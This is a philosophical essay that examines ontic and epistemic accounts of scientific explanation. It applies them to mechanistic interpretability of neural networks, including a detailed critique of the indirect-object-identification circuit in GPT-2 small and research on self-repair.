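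Potochnik and Catherine Elgin try to distinguish acceptable accounts from unacceptable ones by requiring an account to be "true enough", which means that people can safely neglect its departures from the truth. The audience's purpose helps to set how much falsehood is safe, but whether an account meets that standard depends on the facts. A doctor who treats ulcers can't safely neglect the fact that a bacterium causes them, so the stress theory isn't true enough for that purpose.

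The reverse case is an accurate account that nobody can follow. Hochstein cites a 2012 experiment by Braverman and colleagues, who told participants that a passage was unintelligible. Participants with a strong background in science were then less likely to call the passage an explanation. This counts against Craver's claim that ordinary speech favours the ontic sense, but it doesn't show that these participants use the word correctly. They might still have agreed that the passage described exactly why the phenomenon occurs.

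### Accounts that require both

Illari (2013) argues that a good mechanistic explanation must meet both ontic and epistemic constraints, and that Craver and Bechtel already agree on this. Craver accepts that facts about mechanisms alone don't determine how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture. Bechtel thinks researchers have only a possible explanation until they match the operations in their model to real parts.

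Illari's examples show why neither kind of constraint is enough. A scientist in a laboratory might point at something and say, "We think it's that thing, there, that's doing it." The scientist may be right but has conveyed almost nothing. Plato described the soul as a chariot with two horses that pull in opposite directions, which isn't literally true but helps people think about inner conflict.

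She also argues that neither kind of constraint is more basic. Craver argues that an explanation must identify causes, because a model can lead people to expect a phenomenon without explaining it. Bechtel could equally argue that an explanation must convey understanding, because someone can identify the causes without explaining the phenomenon. Each argument works only if one already accepts that philosopher's view of what explanations are mainly for.

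However, Illari's own discussion suggests a difference between the two constraints. She notes that physicists once found it impossible to accept that bodies could act on each other at a distance but later got used to the idea, and she concludes that experience of the world shapes what people find intelligible. It also follows that people can learn to follow a true account that baffles them, whereas learning cannot make a false account true. This is a reason to give accuracy some priority when the two constraints conflict, but it doesn't help when an account is so complex that nobody could ever learn to follow it.

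In a 2015 paper, van Eck argues from the order of discovery that epistemic constraints come first. As Oleksowicz quotes him, researchers infer how a mechanism's activities relate to a phenomenon from correlated changes in what they monitor, and this makes explanation "fundamentally epistemic". Van Eck could make a better argument from the choice of phenomenon. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound, and a part can matter to one and hardly at all to the other. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the two to explain before they can list "all and only the relevant factors", as Craver requires. But this decision only settles the question, and which parts are relevant still depends on the heart.

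Sheredos (2016) doubts that an explanation can meet both kinds of constraint at once. He argues that generality is an epistemic norm, and that scientists can't satisfy it just by describing a mechanism accurately. Neuroscientists speak of "the mechanism of the action potential", but they aren't all studying the same nerve cell. They share a conception of a *type* of mechanism, not a mechanism itself. A model that closely fits a pyramidal cell, for example, will not closely fit a fast-firing Purkinje cell. Sheredos therefore assigns the two kinds of success to different phases of research. Scientists form a general category, examine particular cells in detail, and then revise the category. He describes this process as a "zig-zag between distinct explanatory practices" (quoted in Oleksowicz).

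Research may well proceed in this way, but the conflict is less sharp than Sheredos suggests. A model can be both general and accurate if it leaves out the details in which the cells differ. For example, channels in the membrane open and close with the voltage in both pyramidal and Purkinje cells. But no single model can apply to every cell and also capture the full detail of each.

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Philipp Haueis also describe how the two kinds of constraint work together over time, and Oleksowicz largely follows them. On their account, researchers discover a mechanism from the bottom up, guided by findings about its parts. When a finding conflicts with the most plausible current model, researchers use epistemic norms to help decide how accurate or complete their next model has to be.

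### Whether the dispute is merely verbal

If both sides want explanations to be accurate and intelligible, they may be disagreeing only about the word "explanation". Wright thought Craver and others had merely assumed that the word is ambiguous, so he tried to settle its meaning with a series of linguistic tests. The word seems ambiguous on one test, which joins two unlike subjects, because it sounds wrong to say that an investigator and some oxygen canisters explained a plane crash. But it fails many other tests for ambiguity. "That bank is not a bank" can be true if the speaker is pointing at a riverbank, but Wright can find no true reading of "To explain is to not explain". "Explanation" also doesn't mean the same as "cause". Someone can say they could have prevented the cause of a fall, but it sounds odd to say they could have prevented its explanation. Wright concludes that "The mechanism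 explains the phenomenon" is a figure of speech, like "My car refuses to start".

Craver need not accept these results. On his account, "The diagram explains the answer and doesn't explain it" can be read as true, because the diagram informs people about the answer without producing it. Wright also concedes that philosophers can define "explanation" in an ontic sense, but he thinks this would be pointless because the word "mechanism" already expresses that sense.

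A better test is to drop the word "explanation" and have both sides speak only of mechanisms and models. They agree that mechanisms exist whether or not anyone describes them, that models can be true or false, and that a good model is both accurate and intelligible to the scientists who use it. Without the word, they can't state the question of whether the explanation is the mechanism or the model, so that part of the dispute seems to be verbal.

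Oleksowicz goes further and agrees with Wright and van Eck that the turn to norms abandons the ontic conception, leaving only a debate within the epistemic view. His own table of the two camps makes this doubtful. It lists Illari as a main representative of the ontic conception, even though she did more than anyone to bring about the turn to norms. A philosopher who accepts both ontic and epistemic constraints, as she does, can be placed in either camp.

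Hochstein proposes that every scientific explanation has a communicative, a representational and an ontic dimension. He argues that how good an explanation is in one dimension always depends on the others, so these are not just separate senses of the word "explanation". He tests this claim on neoclassical economics. The philosopher Chrysostomos Mantzavinos holds that its models explain because they bring many markets under a few principles, whether or not they identify any causes. Hochstein replies that only facts about causes can show whether those principles are real or mere coincidences. The economist Alfred Eichner had rejected the models for this kind of reason, because he thought many of their assumptions about the economy were false.

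However, Hochstein's ontic dimension is less ontic than it sounds. He counts scientists' accurate commitments about the world as part of an explanation, along with their models and practices. A commitment is a state of mind, so a defender of Craver's view will say that Hochstein has described a complicated representation. But he does identify a disagreement that remains after everyone has accepted both constraints. Some philosophers hold that a highly idealised model can explain a phenomenon even if it identifies none of the things on which the phenomenon depends. For example, they count the equations physicists use to predict how water flows as an explanation, even though the equations do not mention molecules. Ontic theorists can't accept this unless the equations also convey something about what produces the flow.

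Hochstein tries to satisfy both sides by including in the explanation what physicists know about molecules, even though the equations leave it out. He borrows Povich's example of liquid crystals, whose particles are often shaped like rods. The standard equations fail for these fluids unless physicists modify them, so physicists need to know something about the particles to tell when the equations apply. Using the model therefore depends on knowledge of the mechanism, but the example doesn't settle whether that knowledge is part of the explanation or only tells physicists where they can use the model. The two sides would still disagree about whether the equations alone are an explanation.

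They would also differ when accuracy and intelligibility conflict. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know how the nerve cell's membrane changes with voltage. In the same paper, they called their equations a "sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena and only an "empirical description". Hochstein compares judging an explanation to checking a used car, where the buyer inspects the parts that raise concern and trusts the rest. This helps find faults, but it doesn't tell a scientist whether to keep a relevant detail that makes a model more complete but harder to follow. Craver's norm favours keeping it. Potochnik would leave it out if it did not bear on what the audience wanted to know, and would call the shorter account the better explanation.

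## Applying the ontic view to neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the ontic view part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. On their account, an explanation of a neural network belongs to the field only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They still expect some explanations of other kinds to be useful in practice.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that picks words from the network's probabilities and may use other software or write out its reasoning before it answers. An explanation of the chatbot's answer based on that written reasoning is a system-level explanation. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a process from cause to effect without gaps. For example, "the heated rod got longer because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart" describes what happens inside the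 rod, whereas "the rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" only cites a law. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is wrong.

According to the paper, ontic explanations "consist of real, physical entities". The explanation that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off the desk, gives every step but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. The explanation that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms is ontic but leaves out the steps.

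Craver would call the sentence about the aether a bad text and say that no explanation in the ontic sense corresponds to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead call the text itself ontic or non-ontic, depending on whether the things it mentions exist. Their usage is closer to Illari's "ontic constraints", which an epistemic theorist can accept, than to the claim that the mechanism itself is the explanation.

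### The explanation inside the network

Another part of their account is much closer to Craver's. They hold that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, and reject the view that it is an oracle that makes predictions without reasons. They call the ideal version of such an explanation the "ur-explanation", after the German prefix for an origin. It explains how the model behaves on some range of inputs in terms of the structures the model learned in training.

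Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean compressibility. An equation and the starting conditions are enough to recover a pendulum's position at every moment, without storing each one. Similarly, a network that has learned a general pattern should have a description much shorter than a list of its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, in which case the ur-explanation may not be very interesting.

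The ur-explanation consists of computations over representations, and the paper's test for a representation comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose researchers think that a certain activation in GPT-2 small represents the name "Mary". A simple classifier should be able to read the name from the activation. The model should do worse at its task when the researchers remove this information. And when they patch the activation into a run on a sentence about someone else, the model should become more likely to treat that sentence as if it contained "Mary". The last condition is included because a representation must be able to misrepresent.

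Explanatory faithfulness measures how well a researcher's explanation captures what the network does. An explanation *E* gives intermediate values $s_i$ for each layer *i*, and the model has its own activations $x_i$ there. *E* is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs *D* to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ at every layer. The paper does not specify a measure of closeness, but one simple choice is the average distance between the two:

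$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D} \lVert s_i(u) - x_i(u) \rVert$$

A perfectly faithful explanation would have $\delta_i = 0$ for every layer. The false rule that GPT-2 small repeats the first name is behaviourally faithful on sentences where the right name comes first. But if the model works by discarding the name that occurs twice, some of its activations encode which name that is, and no step in the false rule would predict those activations.

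Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a match of this kind is evidence of what is really in the network, adapting an argument from Hilary Putnam. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. In their version, if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations pass Harding's test, it would be a miracle if the network worked quite differently. They conclude that features are real and that the ur-explanation is unique. But accurate prediction is weaker evidence for features than this suggests, since nineteenth-century physicists made accurate predictions with theories of light that included an aether, which is the paper's own example of something unreal.

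### Is circuit efficiency unreal?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give an example of a non-ontic explanation from machine learning. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies a surprising event in training called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, long after its performance on the training examples has become nearly perfect, it starts to get the new ones right.

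The proposed explanation begins with what training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ falls as the network gives the right answers with more confidence, which requires larger logits. *P* measures the overall size of the network's weights, and the constant α sets how heavily training penalises large weights. Varma and colleagues suppose that the network can contain two circuits that fit the training examples, one that memorises them and one that uses a general rule. The more efficient circuit produces the same logits with smaller weights, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the other. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises the training examples before it generalises.

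The researchers also predicted what would happen with different amounts of data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each further example it stores, while a general rule already covers new examples. So memorising should be more efficient below some critical number of examples. When they took a network that had already grokked and trained it further on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising and again did badly on new examples. Near the critical dataset size, a network improved late in training but reached only 83% accuracy on new examples. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either behaviour before. They also measured the efficiency of both kinds of circuit on datasets of different sizes, and the results fitted the theory.

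Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that this explanation is non-ontic because of its "hypothesised efficiency metric". But unlike the aether, efficiency is a real property of the network. It relates the size of the logits to the size of the weights, and researchers can compute both. Efficiency isn't one of the network's parts, but it can still explain the network's behaviour, just as a car's fuel consumption can explain why its tank is empty. On Povich's broader version of the ontic view, the explanation would count as ontic if grokking depends on efficiency, and the experiments with smaller datasets are good evidence that it does.

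Two differences are better reasons to separate the efficiency theory from an account like Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary sentences. Varma and colleagues explain why training changes a network, whereas Wang and colleagues explain how a trained network gets from a sentence to a name. The efficiency theory also doesn't specify the steps in either of the two circuits it compares, which is the kind of gap that the causal-mechanistic condition forbids. The label "non-ontic" would better suit the simulation that Varma and colleagues used to check that their assumptions are enough to produce grokking. It represents the two circuits as fixed lookup tables whose strength training can adjust. The circuits in real networks are not lookup tables, and the researchers warn that the simulation does not predict the details of real cases.

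### Páez's dilemma

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), Páez argues that philosophers should not apply theories of scientific explanation to neural networks. He is replying to Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that complexity never makes a phenomenon unexplainable. Páez thinks this claim is either trivial or false when applied to networks. If an explanation is just the set of causes that produce an output, known or unknown, the claim is trivial, because every output has causes. If an explanation has to be a true text about those causes, he thinks the claim is false, because people cannot always provide one.

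Erasmus and colleagues described such a text for a network that classifies images. It lists every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The network's answer follows from this list by deduction, as Hempel required. Páez objects that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel said that a law can't be equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, which is what a trained network's weights are. This is a good objection to using Hempel's model, but it doesn't affect the ontic view, which doesn't require laws.

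Páez has two further objections. He points out that a network's layers are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the others, and nobody can connect the weights to recognisable features of the image. He also claims that nobody can verify the values of the weights, because many different settings would be equally accurate. He writes that the true description of the network is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

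The claim about verification confuses two problems. The training data don't determine a single setting of the weights, but a researcher with a copy of the network can read the weights from the file instead of inferring them from the data. OpenAI published GPT-2 small, so anyone can check a list of its weights. Páez's claim holds for outsiders who study a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. He is right about nonlinearity, which makes the list hard to understand, but a list can be true even if nobody understands it.

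So the second half of the dilemma needs revising. If any true text counts as an explanation, people can explain every output of an open network by printing the weights and the calculation, and the claim that networks are explainable is nearly as trivial as before. If people must also be able to understand the text, the claim is no longer trivial, but nobody has shown whether it is true. Páez himself would drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he measures by what people can do, such as saying how the output would change if the input were different.

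### What excludes the list of weights

The trivial answer is also a problem for explanatory faithfulness. Suppose the explanation *E* is the network itself, written out as a full list of weights and operations. The intermediate values in *E* are then the network's own activations, so $\delta_i = 0$ at every layer and for every input. No other explanation can do better, so by the definition alone, each network is its own best explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, made a similar point in 2019, writing that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model".

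Craver need not be embarrassed by this. On his view the list is only a text about the working network, and it has to meet his norm of relevance. This norm excludes a lot. Wang and colleagues' circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and if they are right, the other 118 have little bearing on the choice of "Mary". Each head has four tables of 768 × 64 weights, however, so the text would still contain

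$$26 \times 4 \times 768 \times 64 \approx 5.1 \text{ million}$$

numbers. Craver could go further. Changing any one of these weights by a millionth would leave the model's preference for "Mary" as it was, so the exact value of the weight isn't relevant to the phenomenon. What is relevant is whatever has to stay the same for the preference to survive, for example that a certain head copies names. In this way the norm leads from the list to a more abstract description, without any appeal to what readers can follow.

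Craver's norm, that an explanation should include all and only the relevant factors, leads to a short description only if the network has one. A network could owe its success to a million unrelated facts about names, each of which makes a difference. An account that met the norm would then have to list all million facts, and it would be too long for anyone to use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude the list in a different way. They discuss something similar, the complete record of a network's calculation on one input, which amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and say it is typically not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Elsewhere they suggest that an explanation people can understand should be short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of weights and doesn't depend on the number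 of inputs. A list of weights doesn't meet this standard because its length grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Compression isn't obviously an epistemic demand, because whether a network has a short description depends mostly on the network and only partly on the language of the description. But the paper observes that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. It concludes that only compressions that help people understand are explanations, which is the epistemic theorist's criterion.

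Ayonrinde and Jaburi could also rely on the ur-explanation. Their paper first describes a faithful explanation as one that matches the ur-explanation, then defines faithfulness by comparing activations. An explanation can meet the second criterion without meeting the first, since the list of weights matches every activation but doesn't describe the network in terms of learned structures. However, the network learned its weights too, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need to say why features are better. Their reasons are again that features allow shorter accounts that people can follow.

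They acknowledge how much depends on people being able to understand explanations. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important about how a system like this behaves, or, in the weaker version, most of what is important. They offer no argument for it, and say the field could not succeed unless at least the weaker version were true. A network might instead rely on what they call alien concepts, which no explanation could make comprehensible to a human. Such a network's behaviour would still have an explanation only on the ontic view.

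### Whether a network is a mechanism

A more basic problem with the definition is that ontic explanations are supposed to consist of physical entities, yet the same paper calls neural networks "mathematical objects" and describes them as inherently abstract rather than physical. If both statements are literally true, no explanation in terms of a network's parts can be ontic, and nothing belongs to the field as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it.

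Páez accepts half of this conclusion. He says that causal talk about networks is "purely analogical", because nodes pass each other numbers, not physical quantities. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but he doubts that anyone could match them to the network's operations, and the program may use different circuits each time it runs. He concludes that there is "no genuine mechanism to speak of".

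Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations of AI have mostly proceeded without answering the question. Kästner and Crook propose in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers study complex networks the way biologists study organisms, since nobody designed how a trained network works. Biologists break a phenomenon into simpler functions and look for the parts that perform them. They may then put the system back together to check whether they were right.

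Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families according to what they respond to, such as lines or colour contrasts. They then traced the connections back from neurons that respond to curves. To rule out that these neurons detected particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial images. The neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. One researcher then set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences.

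Kästner and Crook's account doesn't need the ontic view. They assume that any information that makes a system less opaque to someone can function as an explanation, so they treat explanations as representations. On their account, researchers look for "epistemically relevant elements", which are robust patterns that sustain the system's behaviour and matter to a particular person's goals. These patterns exist in the network regardless of who studies it, but their relevance depends on the person.

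Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same methods and asks whether networks are genuine mechanisms. He sees a difficulty in Craver's demand that a mechanistic explanation leave no gaps, since descriptions of networks normally omit the hardware. He replies that such a description can still serve as a mechanism sketch, with the physical details left blank. He also borrows Gualtiero Piccinini's idea of a functional mechanism, whose parts are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. Piccinini applies the idea to Turing machines that nobody has built, which relate to real computers roughly as triangles in geometry relate to triangular objects. Rabiza leaves the ontic status of networks open and argues that the methods work whatever the answer is.

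This will satisfy a researcher, but it doesn't answer Páez, who could agree that the methods work and still call the talk of mechanisms an analogy. Activation patching offers a better reply. The researcher overwrites a number stored in a computer, and this changes the numbers the machine computes afterwards, which is ordinary cause and effect. Nobody can intervene on a mathematical function in this way, because replacing one of its intermediate values defines a different function and leaves the original unchanged. Different circuits in the chip may carry out the computation on each run, but that doesn't matter much. Different ions cross the membrane each time a nerve cell fires, and Craver still counts the action potential as the product of a mechanism.

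The reply depends on defining a mechanism's parts by their function, as Piccinini proposes, because an attention head need not occupy any fixed place on a chip. The early mechanists Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver identified parts by their physical properties and location, and by that standard a head is not a part. GPT-2 small also exists in many copies, so a claim about "its" heads is a claim about a type, and Wright and van Eck's objection about general explanations applies to it. The definition would be easier to defend if Ayonrinde and Jaburi dropped the word "physical" and required only, as Povich does, that an explanation tell people what the behaviour really depends on.

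### Concepts and goals

A similar conflict arises when Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who define the field by its ontic explanations, argue that the ideal explanation depends on the interpreter. It depends on the concepts the interpreter already has, on theoretical assumptions such as those built into sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of candidate features), and on the interpreter's goals. The paper quotes the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A regulator who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system, for example, needs a more precise explanation than an engineer who only wants to steer a model roughly in the right direction.

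Much of this is compatible with the ontic view. A hiking map and a road map of the same valley serve different people, but the accuracy of both depends on the valley. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can say that the ur-explanation is like the valley and that interpreters choose among maps of it. But they define the ur-explanation as an *idealised explanation*, and if what is ideal varies with the interpreter, the ur-explanation might too. To avoid this, they would have to say that the ur-explanation is ideal only in its accuracy.

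Faithfulness has the same dependence. Building on Vaintrob, the paper says that interpreters must also choose a metric, and that this choice reflects their values. Suppose one explanation predicts a layer's activations almost exactly, but makes a small error in the one direction that determines whether later layers produce "Mary" or "John". A second explanation makes larger errors, but only in directions that don't affect later layers. The first is more faithful by the average distance $\delta_i$, but the second better explains how the network selects the name.

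An ontic theorist can reply that researchers choose what to explain, just as they can choose to explain how the heart pumps blood or how it makes a sound. Once they have decided to explain the choice of name, facts about the later layers determine which errors matter.

### The view that nothing is waiting inside

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that ur-explanations are "always-already present" in a trained network. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, arguing that the objects of explanation come about through what people do together and are "not waiting fully formed inside the model". They start from a theory of the mind in which people understand things by using them. A piece of metal on a wooden handle is a hammer to those who have hammered nails or watched others do so. Likewise, they consider a system explainable to the extent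 that it gives people something they can use to check it, correct it and coordinate with each other.

They compare two systems in an imaginary clinic that decides whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One is a simple score:

$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

One system sends patients with a score of at least 2 to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then shows raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), the score rises to 2.5, and the nurse can say exactly why the decision changed. The other system is a chatbot that gives fluent reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

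The complete list of weights is an excellent explanation of the simple score. The list of GPT-2 small's weights is accurate in the same way, and the main difference is that nobody can use it. This supports the suspicion that the longer list fails largely for epistemic reasons.

Pafla and colleagues then criticise attempts to look inside language models, such as a study by the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers drew diagrams of how features influence one another while a model answers a question. They could interpret the diagrams for only about 35% of prompts, and they grouped related features by hand to make the diagrams readable. Pafla and colleagues see a danger of what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called an inscription error, in which researchers impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for something they discovered there. The danger is real, but Anthropic's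 researchers also tested the connections in their diagrams by disturbing the model. A disturbance can fail to have the predicted effect whatever label the researchers gave the feature, so human labels don't make the whole diagram a human invention.

Pafla and colleagues' positive proposal is open to the objection that a false story can satisfy an audience. In another of their scenes, a clinic's screen calls ticket numbers out of order and the waiting patients start to argue. An AI system displays the message "Triage override applied" with a list of medical reasons, which doesn't help. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident and that normal order will resume after the next two calls, which will be emergencies. The patients sit down again. Pafla and colleagues count the announcement as an explanation because it restored the queue. But it would have done so just as well if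 the clerk had invented the accident, and whether a bus had crashed did not depend on what anyone in the waiting room believed.

Their claim is narrower than their slogan. They are concerned with people who use chatbots for everyday work, and they accept that methods for looking inside a model can help experts audit and debug it. A doctor with five minutes to decide about a patient has little use for a circuit diagram, even a correct one. But this doesn't show that the network lacks a structure for the diagram to describe.

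## What a claim to have found a circuit asserts

A circuit that many researchers have checked is the easiest case for examining whether a network contains the structure that a circuit diagram describes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small the most studied language model circuit. Other groups have repeated parts of the work with different methods, so we can see which results depend on the network and which depend on the researchers' decisions.

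### Choosing what to explain

Wang and colleagues chose the Mary-and-John sentences partly because a simple rule solves them: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The right answer is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They filled their fifteen templates from a list of 100 first names and about twenty places and objects. Each of these words was a single token, so that positions lined up from one sentence to the next.

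They also chose how to score the model. GPT-2 small's 99.3% success rate is the share of prompts on which it scored the right name above the other name. The right name's average probability was only 49%, and much of the rest went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. The scoring may account for some of the difference, since a stricter test would require the right name to beat every other word.

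Another choice was to compute the ablation averages over contrast sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", instead of over the original sentences. Every original sentence repeats a name, so an average over those would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the task requires.

The contrast sentences therefore help define the explanandum. Both sets of sentences call for a name at the end, so ablation leaves intact whatever makes the model produce a name. Using the logit difference similarly excludes from the circuit any head that raises the scores of all names equally, because such a head would not change the difference between "Mary" and "John". The circuit is supposed to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", given that it will output a name.

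### Tracing the heads back from the output

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they ran the model on an original sentence but replaced the head's contribution to the final logits with its contribution on a contrast sentence. They held all other heads at their original values so the change could not reach the output through them. Replacing the contributions of three heads in the last layers greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name, while replacing those of two other heads increased it.

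The researchers next looked for earlier heads that influence the first three. An attention head computes a "query" at its current position and compares it with a "key" at each earlier position to decide where to attend. Patching only the routes into the three heads' queries led to four more heads, and repeating the procedure led to heads in still earlier layers. Wang and colleagues then grouped the heads by what they appeared to do:

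| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| Previous Token | 2 | Supply the Induction Heads with the preceding word |
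| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names when the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence for the Name Movers' role is good. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

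For the S-Inhibition Heads (the "S" stands for the subject, here "John"), Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding experiment. They suspected that these heads transmit two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. They patched in outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were reversed, or in which the name was random. The resulting logit difference was close to

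$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works in the same way for the name, with 0 for a random name. With both signals reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The roles of the earliest heads are less certain. Wang and colleagues list several checks they didn't have time for, such as testing whether the Duplicate Token Heads' weights compare tokens for a match. They also didn't investigate how the Induction Heads, already known for continuing repeated sequences, come to signal a position.

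Wang and colleagues chose attention heads as the units of their circuit and left the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) running in every test of it. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model favoured the wrong name on average. So the 26 heads do not produce the answer alone. They account for how information moves between positions, while the MLPs do further work that nobody had described.

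### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit against three criteria. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference after ablating every head outside the circuit, and $F(M) = 3.56$ is the intact model's average. The first criterion, faithfulness, compares the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

The gap is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference. This figure measures behavioural faithfulness, since the formula compares only outputs. An appendix table implies a lower figure of about 74%, because it lists the circuit's score as 2.62 before any head is removed.

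A smaller circuit also scored better on faithfulness. The researchers built a "naïve" version with half as many heads, omitting the Backup and Negative Name Movers among others, and its gap was only 0.1. A circuit can have a small gap while missing much of what the network uses. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. One copy alone would be perfectly faithful, but a description of only that copy would be seriously incomplete.

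The completeness criterion addresses this problem. It requires that the circuit and the model still agree after the researcher removes the same set of heads *K* from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example, removing the first copy leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still works using the second. Testing every set was impractical, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets and each whole class of heads, and found small gaps. They then searched for larger gaps by building up sets one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets they list contain four to seven heads from several classes, and they do not explain what the circuit is missing.

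Minimality requires every head *v* in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each *v* there must be a set *K* of other heads such that, once they are gone, removing *v* as well has a large effect:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This test is easy to pass because the researchers could choose a favourable *K* for each head. One Backup Name Mover passed because removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after all the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers had been removed. The formula also counts changes in either direction, so one Name Mover passed even though removing it after the other two *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

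Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". The failure on completeness is the most serious, because it shows that heads or connections outside the circuit can contribute in ways the published account doesn't describe.

### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers by accident. They removed all three Name Movers to check that they had not missed similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They ranked these heads by their effect and "arbitrarily" kept the eight that exceeded a 2% threshold and belonged to no other class. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, but two copy both names equally, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

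Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this kind of compensation on ordinary text and in several families of models. They call it self-repair and measure it by comparing two changes that follow when a researcher ablates a head:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

*DE* is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. In the paper's example, a head adds 0.5, so ablating it gives $\Delta DE = -0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

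Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is usually incomplete, varies greatly from one token to the next, and has several causes. Before the model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream according to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. In other cases, a later component had been partly cancelling the head's output and has less to cancel once the head is gone. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the Negative Name Movers lowered the correct name's logit less after the removal, and one began to raise it.

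Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important if the model compensates perfectly for its loss. When a hospital's mains power fails and its emergency generator starts, the lights stay on, but no one would conclude that the mains had not been powering them. Ablation shows what the network does without a part, which can differ greatly from what the part does in the intact network. An ontic theorist can therefore hold that the Name Movers normally produce the answer, even though removing them changes little.

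It is harder to decide whether the backup heads belong to the circuit. They do little in the intact model on these sentences, so Craver's norm of relevance would exclude them from an explanation of its ordinary answers. It would include them in an explanation of why the model still succeeds after damage. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads move names on more general text, so the label "backup" describes their behavior on Wang and colleagues' task, not a fixed property.

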